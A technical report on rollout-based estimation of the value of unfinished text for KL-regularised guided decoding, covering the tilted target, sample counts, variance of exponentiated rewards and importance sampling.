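# Estimating the value of unfinished text by sampling continuations and scoring them with a whole-sequence reward

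## Background: finished-text rewards, unfinished text and rollouts

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called a decoder uses these probabilities to pick one token and append it to the text. The programs that score the text usually need all of it. For example, a unit test can run a finished function, but half a function crashes, and a checker for a mathematics problem uses the final answer, which comes last.

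Rollouts are one way to apply a finished-text reward to unfinished text. The model writes several possible endings, the judge scores each finished version, and the average score is an estimate of how promising the unfinished text was. The decoder can use such estimates to choose the next token.

### Why not score the unfinished text directly?

Some judges are reward models, neural networks that developers train on pairs of responses to give a higher number to the one people preferred. These networks can also score half a response, but that score may be unreliable because training usually uses only the network's output on the last token of a complete response.

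In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) found that a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better of two finished responses 92.6% of the time, but only 51.1% of the time, close to chance, when shown just the first half of each. Size helped a little, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reaching 60.1% at the halfway point. The same Llama model reached 84.7% on the same halves after extra training that tied its intermediate outputs to its final score, so the halves contain information that standard reward models don't learn to use.

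Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, describe two ways in which earlier decoders coped. Some applied the finished-text reward model to partial text anyway and accepted the errors. Others wrote out a complete response for every candidate next token and scored that, which uses the reward model properly and costs far more computation. (A third option is to train a separate prefix scorer, a model that predicts the value of unfinished text in one pass.)

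### Terms and symbols

The prefix s is the prompt plus the response so far. The base model p is the frozen language model we want to steer. It writes token a after prefix s with probability p(a | s), and sa is the prefix with a appended. Multiplying these probabilities over the T tokens of a finished response y gives its probability, p(y). A rollout is one sampled continuation of s that runs to the end of the response or to a stated cut-off.

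The sequence-level reward r(y) is defined only for finished responses. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) assigns a reward of zero to every token before the end-of-sequence marker, which receives the full score.

The simplest use of such a reward is best-of-N sampling, which draws M complete responses from the base model, scores them all and keeps the best. (M counts complete responses because N will count rollouts.) This never requires judging unfinished text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) contrasts it with token-level guidance, which changes the next-token probabilities during writing. Mudgal and colleagues note two drawbacks of best-of-N sampling. The user sees nothing until all M responses are complete, and reaching a high reward may require an unreasonably large M.

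### What guided decoding aims at

Maximising r alone is a bad goal when r comes from a learned model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason, which is that a policy may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π, meaning any distribution over responses,

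KL(π ‖ p) = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y) / p(y) ).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π favours responses that the base model would rarely write. The KL-regularised objective is then

J(π) = (average of r(y) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ p).

The reward temperature β controls how strongly divergence from the base model is penalized. For scale, Mudgal and colleagues use the bound log M − (M − 1)/M for the divergence of best-of-N sampling, where M is the number of responses sampled. The bound is about 1.84 for 16 responses.

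This objective has an exact solution, the tilted target:

q(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over base-model responses.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a proof that takes two lines. Solve the formula for the reward, r(y) = β log( q(y)/p(y) ) + β log Z, and substitute that into J. What remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique best policy. A decoder that samples from any other distribution scores below q by exactly β times its divergence from q.

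A smaller β makes the target distribution give more weight to high-reward responses. If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by one point, the better one is 2.7 times as likely as the other under the target at β = 1, and about 55 times as likely at β = 0.25.

### Two values of a prefix, and the next-token rule

The target q is a distribution over whole responses, and the decoder still has to choose one token. Two averages over base-model continuations matter here. The mean value is the average reward when the base model finishes the text:

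V(s) = average of r(y), with y continued from s by the base model.

For a checker that returns 1 or 0, V(s) is simply the chance that the base model gets it right from here. The exponential value averages a transformed reward over the same continuations:

W(s) = average of exp( r(y)/β ), with y continued from s by the base model.

The exponential value is the one that gives the exact next-token probabilities. The probability that a response drawn from q begins with s is the sum of q(y) over every finished y that begins with s. Each p(y) in that sum splits into p(s), the probability of reaching the prefix, times the probability of the rest given the prefix. The sum over the rest is W(s) by definition, so

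q(s) = p(s) · W(s) / Z.

The same holds for the longer prefix sa. Dividing one by the other gives

q(a | s) = p(a | s) · W(sa) / W(s).

W(s) is the same for every candidate token and only makes the probabilities sum to one. Each token's probability is therefore proportional to its base probability times the exponential value. A decoder that follows this rule at every position draws exactly from q. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove the identity this way in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* and credit Yang and Klein (2021), among others, with noticing it earlier.

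For example, if a checker returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.5, then exp(r/β) is 7.39 for a correct response and 1 for a wrong one. The next token is either A, with base probability 0.7, or B, with 0.3. The base model reaches a correct answer 20% of the time after A and 60% after B. W is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 7.39 = 2.28 after A and 0.4 + 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.83 after B. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 1.59 and 1.45, and normalising them raises B's probability from 0.30 to 0.48. A remains slightly more likely, at 0.52, because the KL penalty preserves some of the base model's preference for it.

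Mudgal and colleagues instead weight tokens by exp( V(sa)/β ), which exponentiates the average rather than averaging the exponentials. The resulting distribution generally differs from q. It is the exact solution of another objective, which applies the reward and the penalty separately at each token.

### Whose continuations should one average?

Both values describe what happens when the unguided base model finishes the text, but the decoder will steer the later tokens too. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Transfer Q*, arguing that base-model continuations are a poor proxy for those of an optimal policy. Their decoder samples the continuations from a second model that has already gone through alignment training.

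The objection is a good one against the mean value, but it can be answered for the exponential value, at least under the KL-regularised objective. Zhang proves that β log W(s) equals the best achievable reward minus penalty from s onward, with all future steering included. An average over the base model's continuations therefore accounts for the guided future without simulating the optimal policy.

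The result depends on the chosen token fully determining the next prefix, as it does in plain text generation. If the model calls tools whose outputs are random, tilting whole trajectories would also shift the tools' outcomes, which the decoder can't control. Zhang shows that the equivalence can then fail.

### What exact values would buy

Coverage is the largest ratio of target probability to base-model probability, and it measures how far the target is from the base model. The ratio can be over whole sequences or over single steps, and the two values can be very different.

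Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy problem. The base model writes T letters, each one a, b or c with equal probability, and the target keeps only the strings that contain no c. (This is the limit of a 0-or-1 reward as β goes to zero.) With T = 20, a whole string contains no c with probability (2/3)²⁰, about one in 3,300, so sampling complete strings and discarding the failures takes about 3,300 tries. A decoder that knows the exact value of each prefix never writes c, so it succeeds on the first try. Coverage is about 3,300 over sequences and 1.5 over single steps.

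No formula gives these values for a real language model. Computing them exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Power Sampling*). But V and W are both averages over text that the base model can generate, so one can estimate them by sampling.

### The basic rollout procedure

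At a prefix s, with a budget of K candidates and N rollouts for each:

1. Choose K candidate next tokens, for instance the K most probable under the base model.
2. Append each candidate a to the prefix and let the base model write N independent continuations of sa, each to the end of the response.
3. Score every finished response with r.
4. Average the scores for each candidate. The estimate of the mean value is V̂(sa) = (1/N) Σ r(yᵢ), and that of the exponential value is Ŵ(sa) = (1/N) Σ exp( r(yᵢ)/β ), where y₁, y₂ and so on are the N finished responses.
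5. Either reweight, sampling a token with probability proportional to p(a | s) · Ŵ(sa), or pick the candidate with the highest estimate.
6. Append the chosen token, discard the rollouts and start again from the new prefix, until the response ends.

In the numerical case above, four rollouts per candidate might give one correct answer after A and two after B. The estimates of W are then 2.60 and 4.19, and B gets probability 0.41 instead of the 0.48 given by the exact rule. Another four rollouts per candidate could give different estimates.

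Each average is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated draws. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of estimate for the lookahead term in its sampler. But an unbiased estimate can be uninformative, so sampled values don't always keep the advantage of exact ones. In the letter problem, a rollout from a good one-letter prefix avoids c in the remaining 19 positions only about once in 2,200 tries. Eight rollouts per candidate would almost certainly all fail, so every estimate would be zero and the decoder could not distinguish a from c.

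Published decoders vary almost every step of the outline above. Some work with a block of tokens or a line of reasoning instead of one token. Chakraborty and colleagues follow the outline but change the model that writes the continuations. Ji and colleagues take the most probable tokens, roll each one out, average the results and resample. Their score is the base model's own likelihood instead of an outside judge's, so the target is p(y) raised to a power α > 1. This is the tilted target again, with log p(y) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). Because a likelihood accumulates token by token, they can also stop rollouts early and still have a score, which isn't possible with a checker that needs the final answer.

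Step 2 takes a lot of computation because choosing a single token requires K × N completed responses. With 10 candidates and 8 rollouts each, that is 80 responses.

### Where the idea came from

In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) faced the same mismatch with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Their discriminator could score only finished sequences, but the generator needed feedback at every position. So at each position, Yu and colleagues completed the partial sequence N times, which they called Monte Carlo search, and averaged the discriminator's scores to get the estimate V̂ of step 4. They compared this to Go and chess, where players give up an immediate gain for a win that only shows at the end.

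SeqGAN used the estimates only to train its generator and, unlike the decoders described above, ran no rollouts when generating text. Its experiments were also tiny by present standards, with small recurrent networks and, in the main synthetic test, sequences of 20 tokens. In that test, a second network with random weights served as the true data source, so the error could be measured exactly. The error fell from 9.038 with ordinary training to 8.736 with SeqGAN. A rival method that also used rollouts, but scored them with BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, reached 8.946, which suggests that the quality of the scorer mattered a good deal. The contribution of the rollouts themselves is harder to determine because no method in the comparison used the discriminator without rollouts.

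Recent experiments use much larger models. Most use models with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and so do all three models that Markovic-Voronov and colleagues test. This is still far fewer than the strongest systems of 2026 have. The mathematics does not depend on size, because p can be any distribution over token sequences and the next-token rule still holds. But a larger model may change how often continuations succeed and how widely their rewards vary, which largely determine how many rollouts an estimate needs.

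## Theory: how many rollouts an average reward needs

The average of N rollout scores is unbiased because each score has mean V(s). The rollouts are independent, so the variances of their scores add up, and dividing the sum by N divides the variance by N²:

Var( V̂(s) ) = N · Var(r) / N² = Var(r) / N.

Var(r) is the variance of the reward across continuations of s. *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states this formula for any score of a language model's text with finite variance, and shows how next-token probabilities can sometimes reduce the variance. The square root of the estimate's variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

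For a checker that returns 1 or 0, Var(r) is V(1 − V). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and shrinks to zero as success becomes certain or impossible. With V = 0.5, eight rollouts give a standard error of 0.18.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the same variance for independent rollouts but argues that real rollouts from one prefix share errors. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then N rollouts give as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. Emadi measured ρ at about 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. At that correlation, eight rollouts would give less information than two independent ones.

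This limit shouldn't apply to a decoder that samples each continuation separately. An error in the prefix lowers the success rate of every continuation, but that lower rate is V(s), the quantity the decoder is estimating. Pooling data from prefixes of different difficulty makes outcomes from the same prefix look correlated, which matters when estimating an average across prefixes.

### Guaranteed accuracy for K candidates

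A decoder that compares K candidates needs all K estimates to be good at once. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without any knowledge of the variance. For rewards between 0 and 1, it reads

probability that |V̂ − V| ≥ ε is at most 2 · exp(−2Nε²).

The chance that at least one of the K estimates misses by ε is at most K times this. Setting 2K · exp(−2Nε²) equal to δ, the failure probability one is willing to accept, and solving for N gives

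N = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

With K = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 5.99 and N is about 1,200, so choosing one token takes about 12,000 completed responses.

The number of candidates has little effect because it sits inside the logarithm. A hundred candidates need about 1,660 rollouts each, and a guarantee that covers every position of a 500-token response, with ten candidates at each, needs about 2,440. The tolerance has a much larger effect. With ten candidates, ε = 0.01 needs about 30,000 rollouts each. The number of rollouts also grows with the square of the reward's range, so a reward that spans ten points instead of one needs 100 times as many for the same ε.

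*Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) applies the one-candidate version of this bound to rollouts on a tree of reasoning steps. With eight rollouts, the bound guarantees an error below 0.48 at 95% confidence, which is a very weak guarantee for a quantity between 0 and 1.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for the largest possible variance. A normal approximation puts the ten-candidate count at about 790 when V = 0.5 and about 150 when V = 0.05. V is unknown in advance, but a decoder can estimate the variance as it samples and stop early. Sajed, Chung and White (2018), in *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions*, tested such a stopping rule on two standard control problems, Mountain Car and Puddle World. It typically took 10 to 100 times as many samples as an idealised procedure that was given the variability of the averages.

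When Sajed and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01, their rollout counts rose from roughly 1,000 to 10,000 in Mountain Car and from 100,000 to a million in Puddle World. They call this increase exponential, though it is tenfold, less than the 25-fold growth that the 1/ε² rule predicts when the tolerance shrinks fivefold.

### Ranking two candidates

Often the decoder only has to pick the best candidate. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the candidate with the highest estimate is within 2ε of the best one, so the 1,200 rollouts above guarantee a choice within 0.10 of the best. Distinguishing candidates whose values are closer together takes more rollouts.

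Suppose the base model succeeds 55% of the time after token A and 45% after token B. With N rollouts per token, the variance of the difference between the two estimates is the sum of their variances, (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55)/N = 0.495/N. With eight rollouts each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, two and a half times the true gap of 0.10. For the gap to equal two standard errors, N has to be about 200.

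The exact binomial probabilities are somewhat better than that suggests. With eight rollouts each, A scores higher 56% of the time, the two tie 18% of the time, and B scores higher 26% of the time. A decoder that breaks ties at random therefore picks A about 65% of the time. With 200 rollouts each, B scores higher only about 2% of the time.

N grows with one over the square of the gap. Success rates of 0.525 and 0.475 need about 800 rollouts each, while rates of 0.6 and 0.2, from the worked example in the Background, need only ten.

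Adding candidates also creates a selection effect that inflates the highest estimate. If ten candidates all have a true success rate of 0.5 and each gets eight rollouts, the highest of the ten estimates will average 0.76. Each estimate is unbiased, but the decoder picks the largest, which is usually high by luck. The choice itself does no harm here because the candidates are equally good, but the winning score greatly overstates the chance of success.

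### Where the variance comes from

So a small number of rollouts is enough where the choice of token makes a large difference, but close to useless where the difference is small. It would help to know how often large differences occur.

Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, starts from the fact that appending a token to a text involves no chance. The only randomness in a rollout is the model's own choice of tokens, provided that the judge always gives the same text the same score. Let σ²(s) be the variance of V(sa) when the base model draws the next token a. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the reward in two:

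Var(r given s) = σ²(s) + average over a of Var(r given sa).

The last term splits the same way at the next position, and so on to the end of the response. The total is therefore the sum of the average σ² at each remaining position.

In the Background's example, the base model succeeds 20% of the time after A (probability 0.7) and 60% after B (probability 0.3), or 32% overall. The variance of the reward is therefore 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.218. The choice between A and B contributes 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.034, about 15% of the variance. The remaining 0.184 comes from later tokens, and the decoder has to average out this noise to compare A with B.

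A position adds nothing if all the likely tokens lead to equally good results, however unsure the model is about its wording. Li calls a position a critical fork when its σ² exceeds a chosen threshold, and describes the variance as arriving in discrete pulses at these forks. (Li also gives a way to rule out many positions from the next-token probabilities alone, without rollouts.)

The identity limits the number of large contributions to the variance. For a 0-or-1 reward, the total variance is at most 0.25, and an even choice between continuations whose success rates differ by 0.2 contributes 0.01. A response can therefore contain at most 25 such choices on average, regardless of its length. The identity doesn't by itself prove that the variance is concentrated, because a thousand tiny contributions could add up to the same total.

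There is some evidence of sharp forks in real text. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a search for single tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct answer. The search splits a solution into smaller and smaller segments, stopping when a segment barely changes the success rate or contains only one token. In one mathematics solution, the token "negative" moved the model from possible failure to likely success, and a later token put the solution at risk again. The search can miss forks whose effects cancel within a segment, so it can't reliably count forks.

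*Cliff Tokens* (2026) runs rollouts from every token position to find tokens at which the success rate falls. It rejects the absolute size of the drop as a criterion because of sampling noise. For example, with 64 rollouts per position and a true success rate of 0.5 throughout, the difference between neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 0.09, so a 500-token solution would show many drops of 0.1 from sampling noise alone.

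For value estimates to help, the better token must also be among the K candidates. Li proves that a token drawn from the base model beats the average value V(s) by c or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + c²). In the example, B beats the average by 0.28, so the bound is 0.034/(0.034 + 0.078) = 0.3, which is exactly B's probability. If the good token has probability 0.02, a decoder that draws its candidates from the model needs about 50 draws to get it once, before any rollouts begin.

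### A chain of forks

Li's other main result concerns a task with several forks in a row. At each fork, the base model picks the right token with probability p. The final reward is 1 if every choice is right and 0 otherwise. Just after a right choice, with m forks left, the model has probability P = pᵐ of getting all the remaining forks right.

The value of the prefix before the choice was pP, because the model still had to choose correctly there too. After the right token, the value is P. The right token therefore improves on the prefix by P − pP = (1 − p)P, which is called its advantage. A single rollout from this point returns 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is the square root of P(1 − P). If the decoder knows the prefix's value exactly, the ratio of signal to noise for one rollout is

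SNR = (1 − p)P / √( P(1 − P) ) = (1 − p) · √( P/(1 − P) ).

Averaging N rollouts multiplies the ratio by √N. It reaches 1 when

N = (1 − P) / ( (1 − p)² · P ).

With p = 0.9, this comes to about 720 rollouts when 20 forks remain and about 19,300 when 50 remain. These counts make the advantage equal to only one standard error. Making it equal to two takes four times as many rollouts.

| Forks remaining | P, the chance of success after the right token | Rollouts for SNR = 1 | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one success | Rollouts for ±0.05 on ten candidates |
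| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.59 | 69 | 4 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 190 | 7 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 720 | 24 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 19,300 | 580 | 1,200 |

The fourth column is included because a decoder usually has an easier task than the one Li's formula describes. The formula compares the right token with the prefix's average value, which is only 10% lower. A decoder compares it with the wrong token, whose rollouts all fail, so one success is enough to identify the right token. The first success takes 1/P rollouts on average. This is far fewer than the formula requires, but it still grows exponentially, by a factor of 1/0.9 for each extra fork. Li points out that tree search can't avoid needing about 1/P rollouts either, since it also has to estimate P from rollouts that start after the fork.

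The chain is an extreme case because no continuation can recover from a wrong token. If a wrong token only halved the chance of success, separating the average rewards of the right and wrong tokens by two standard errors would take about 180 rollouts per token with 20 forks left, and about 4,600 with 50.

### Does the cost grow with length or not?

Hoeffding's count does not depend on T, so the last column of the table is the same in every row. The other counts grow exponentially with T. Both results are correct because they concern different kinds of accuracy.

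Hoeffding's inequality controls the additive error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true value. If every candidate's true value is about 0.005, a decoder could score them all as zero and still meet a guarantee of ±0.05, without learning which one is better. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) notes more generally that an estimate of a small mean with low absolute error typically has high relative error.

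Relative error is the error as a fraction of the true value. As Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, notes, bringing the standard error down to a fraction ε of V takes

N = (1 − V) / (V · ε²)

rollouts. Put V = P and ε = 1 − p, and this is Li's formula exactly. Li's result is thus the ordinary price of relative accuracy on a rare event, in a setting where each additional fork makes the event rarer.

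Stronger guarantees have the same dependence on V. *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (2013) gives a sufficient count of 4 · ln(2/δ)/(V · ε²). For a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, that is about 12,000 rollouts at V = 0.12 and 286,000 at V = 0.005. *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) gives a lower bound that also grows as 1/V and applies to every method that works from such outcomes. For the same accuracy and values of V, the bound is about 690 and 16,200 samples on average. If nothing is known about how small V might be, no fixed N can guarantee a relative error, as *Inverse Sampling* also notes.

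Sajed and colleagues combine relative and additive tolerances by requiring an error below ε(|v| + τ), where v is the true value and τ is a constant the user picks. The tolerance is relative when |v| is far above τ and additive when |v| is far below it.

Early in a long chain of forks, a decoder needs to tell very small values apart, and an additive guarantee doesn't help with that. Confusing a value of 0.005 with 0 loses only half a percentage point of success if the unguided base model writes the rest. But if the decoder goes on to choose correctly at every later fork, it always succeeds after the right token and never after the wrong one. Later in the chain, the values are larger and a few rollouts are enough.

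Emadi describes another way the number of rollouts needed can grow exponentially, even when success isn't rare. If later steps often repair early errors or spoil early successes, the outcome depends less and less on the early choice. Suppose that a solution is either on track or off track, that each later step switches it with probability 0.05, and that the reward is 1 if it ends on track. After k steps, the success rates from the two starting points differ by 0.9ᵏ. With 20 steps left, the rates are 0.56 and 0.44, and it takes about 130 rollouts from each starting point to separate them by two standard errors. With 50 steps left, both rates are within 0.003 of one half, and it takes about 75,000 rollouts from each.

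In Emadi's general theorem, at most a fraction η (below 1) of the statistical difference survives each step, and the number of outcomes needed grows at least as fast as (1/η)^n, where n is the number of steps remaining. Emadi's simulations match the theorem closely, but they used artificial chains with η set by hand.

Needing exponentially many rollouts in this kind of case should be less of a problem for guided decoding. If a later step can bring an off-track solution back, the decoder can choose that step when it gets there, so a wrong early choice does little harm even though the choice is hard to evaluate.

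### Do sequence-level rewards need exponentially many samples?

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*. Their method, ADPA, trains a small model on signals from a larger one that has already gone through preference training. To support the claim, they compare how many samples different rewards need to identify the best next token. With ADPA's signal, which covers all next tokens at once, the number of samples is constant. With a reward for each token, it grows with the vocabulary size |A|. With a sequence-level reward, they put the number at |A| to the power T − t, where T − t is the number of tokens left, because the method must explore every possible sequence. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and 20 remaining tokens, that is about 10⁹⁰ samples.

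Gao and colleagues' formula is wrong for estimating the mean value because it counts every possible continuation, and an average doesn't require listing them all. Even if the decoder treated all 32,000 tokens as candidates, Hoeffding's count would be about 2,800 rollouts per candidate, or 90 million in total. No one would run such a decoder, but the number of rollouts it needs doesn't depend on the remaining length. On Li's chain, the number of rollouts does grow exponentially, but by a factor of 1.11 per fork, compared with 32,000 per token in Gao and colleagues' formula.

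But they are writing about the optimal value, which assumes the best possible choices from here on. If that means the highest reward that any continuation can reach, exponential computation is unavoidable in the worst case, such as when the reward is 1 for a single secret string and 0 for everything else. Sparse Sampling, a planning algorithm by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, estimates the optimal value. As *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes it, the algorithm tries every action at each state, samples a few outcomes, repeats this at each of those, and takes the maximum over actions at every level. The tree multiplies in size with each level. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) notes that the computation required doesn't depend on the state's dimension but grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and that a planner with only a black-box simulator can't improve on this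 in the worst case.

But Gao and colleagues' own derivation includes a KL penalty in the optimal value, which they define as β times the logarithm of an average, under the reference model, of exponentiated next-step values. With a sequence-level reward, applying this definition repeatedly to the end of the text gives β log W(s), the quantity in Zhang's theorem, and sampling can estimate W(s). The number of rollouts needed depends on how unevenly exp(r/β) is spread over the base model's continuations. This number can be very large when β is small and high rewards are rare, but it isn't the number of possible strings.

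In their experiment, they trained one student model with a sequence-level reward and one with a token-level reward. The first won 27.7% of comparisons against the ADPA student, and the second won 40.0%. This suggests that finer rewards made training easier in their set-up. But the experiment didn't measure how many rollouts it takes to find a good token, so it doesn't settle the question either. ADPA's constant amount of computation also leaves out the training of the larger model that supplies the signal.

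Learning theory offers some further evidence against a general exponential penalty. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies learning from a fixed set of scored responses. It proves that learning from only the total reward is no harder than learning from a reward for each step, up to factors polynomial in T, if the data cover the states and actions that matter. This condition is demanding for text. The paper's coverage measure compares how often two policies reach the same state, and it can be far smaller than whole-sequence coverage when many paths lead to one state. If the state is the entire prefix, only one path leads to each state, so the two measures are equal at the last token. The theorem therefore rules out an extra exponential penalty for scoring only complete responses, but the coverage term may itself be exponential in T.

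In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to a learner that collects its own data. The number of samples again grows polynomially, as T³/ε² times a coverage term. But they also construct a two-step problem in which a learner needs exponentially many samples with outcome-only feedback but not with per-step feedback. The exponent is the number of parameters in an unknown reward function, not the length of the response. A rollout decoder avoids this difficulty because it can call its reward function at any time.

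### How rare is success?

All of these counts assume the success rate is known. Li's formula requires the number of forks and the chance of passing each one, and neither can be calculated for a real task. The 0.9 in the table is an illustration.

At the start of a response, the chance of passing every fork is the base model's pass rate on the problem, which is easy to estimate by sampling complete responses and counting the successes. The average of V(s) over prefixes sampled from the base model equals this pass rate at every position in the text. So a long response doesn't by itself make success rare. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time using 10,000 tokens, eight rollouts from the prompt all fail only about 6% of the time. With a pass rate of 1%, they all fail about 92% of the time, even if the solution is three lines long.

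## Theory: what changes when rewards are exponentiated

The rollout counts given so far are for estimating the mean value V(s). To sample from the tilted target, a decoder needs the exponential value W(s), the average of exp(r/β). W(s) can rank prefixes differently from V(s), and estimating it often takes more rollouts.

### An example where the two values disagree

Suppose the base model gives tokens A and B equal probability. Every continuation of A earns a reward of 0.5. Continuations of B earn 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The mean values are 0.5 and 0.3, so the mean value favours A. At β = 0.1, the exponential values are

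W(A) = exp(5) ≈ 148

W(B) = 0.3 · exp(10) + 0.7 · exp(0) ≈ 6,609.

Under the tilted target, B is therefore about 45 times as likely as A, with a probability of 97.8%. Mudgal and colleagues weight tokens by exp(V/β), which gives A a weight of exp(5) and B a weight of exp(3), so their rule makes A about 7 times as likely as B.

B scores higher because, by Zhang's theorem, β log W(s) is the maximum achievable value of reward minus penalty from s onward. After A, this value is 0.5. After B, a guided decoder can restrict itself to the successful continuations. The resulting divergence is log(1/0.3) = 1.20, which at β = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.12 and leaves 0.88. So B is the better choice only if the decoder continues to guide the text. If the base model wrote the rest alone, B would succeed 30% of the time and A would be better.

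The ranking depends on β. With u = exp(0.5/β), the two exponential values are equal when 0.3u² − u + 0.7 = 0, which gives u = 7/3 and β ≈ 0.59. Under the target, A ranks higher above that temperature and B ranks higher below it. In general, when β is large, β log W is close to V + Var(r)/(2β), which is the mean value plus a bonus for spread. As β goes to zero, β log W approaches the highest reward that any continuation can reach.

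One rollout measures A exactly. For B, four rollouts all fail 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and eight all fail 5.8% of the time. When they all fail, the estimate of W(B) is 1, and the decoder gives B a probability of 0.7% instead of 97.8%.

### Why variance rises as β falls

The variance of Ŵ(s) is Var(exp(r/β))/N, by the same rule as for the mean value. Only the ratios between candidates affect the next-token probabilities, so the useful measure is the relative variance, which is the variance of exp(r/β) divided by its squared mean. For a checker with success rate V, writing g for exp(1/β),

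relative variance = V(1 − V)(g − 1)² / (1 + V(g − 1))².

Reducing the standard error to 10% of W takes 100 times this many rollouts. The table gives the relative variance for two success rates and for a reward model whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| β | W(B)/W(A) | Relative variance, V = 0.3 | Relative variance, V = 0.005 | Relative variance, normal scores |
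| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.014 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 54 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 8.9 | 8.9 million |
| 0.1 | 45 | 2.3 | 195 | about 10⁴³ |

With a checker, the relative variance levels off at (1 − V)/V as exp(1/β) grows. Failures then add almost nothing to the average, so estimating W amounts to estimating the success rate with low relative error. By Huber's formula from the previous section, this takes about 230 rollouts for B and almost 20,000 when V = 0.005. At β = 1, a success counts only 2.7 times as much as a failure, so missing a rare success changes the estimate little.

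For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the relative variance is exp(σ²/β²) − 1, which has no upper limit. The last column overstates the problem for real reward models at small β, because their scores don't have infinitely long tails. It still shows that β has to be judged against the spread of the scores, since a β of 0.25 is mild when scores vary by 0.1 but unworkable when they vary by 1.

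Coverage bounds the relative variance for any reward. For a continuation y of s, the ratio exp(r(y)/β)/W(s) equals the target's probability for y divided by the base model's. This ratio averages 1 under the base model, and its variance is the relative variance. If C is the largest value of the ratio, the ratio's average square is at most C, so the relative variance is at most C − 1. For a checker, the relative variance approaches this bound as β goes to zero, where C = 1/V.

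A different model can also write the continuations without changing the quantity that the decoder estimates, provided that each one gets a correcting weight. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, use this method, called importance sampling, to prepare data for training. If m is the other model, then

W(s) = average of ( p(y | s)/m(y | s) ) · exp( r(y)/β ), with y continued from s by m.

Suppose m differs from the base model only in succeeding 80% of the time after B, instead of 30%. A success then gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 and a failure 0.7/0.2. The average is still 6,609, but the relative variance falls from 2.33 to 0.25, and eight rollouts all fail only about once in 390,000 tries. Real models differ in more than their success rates, though. The weight is a product of probability ratios, one per token, and a ratio of 1.05 at every token multiplies to about 17,000 over 200 tokens.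 The weights can therefore add more variance than sampling from m removes.

Wang and colleagues also varied the factor that multiplies the reward, which is 1/β in this report's notation. On three code benchmarks, their trained model averaged 30.9% at a factor of 10, 31.8% at 15 and 13.8% at 20. They attribute the drop at 20 to a few high-weight samples dominating the estimates. This fits the theory, but changing the factor also changes the training target, so variance may not be the only cause.

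### The average, its logarithm and the next-token probabilities

A decoder or training method can use the same rollouts to estimate W, log W or the next-token probabilities, but only the estimate of W is unbiased.

The sample average Ŵ(s) is unbiased, but a typical estimate can be far too low, with rare large overestimates making up the difference. With V = 0.005 and β = 0.1, the true W is about 111. If we sample eight rollouts, all eight fail 96% of the time, and the estimate is 1. If exactly one succeeds, the estimate is about 2,750.

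**The logarithm.** log Ŵ(s) is too low on average. The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so an overestimate of W raises it by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.) To find the size of the bias, write Ŵ = W(1 + e), where e is the relative error. For small e,

log Ŵ ≈ log W + e − e²/2.

The average of e is zero, and the average of e² is the relative variance divided by N. The bias is therefore about −(relative variance)/(2N), the same expression Wang and colleagues derive.

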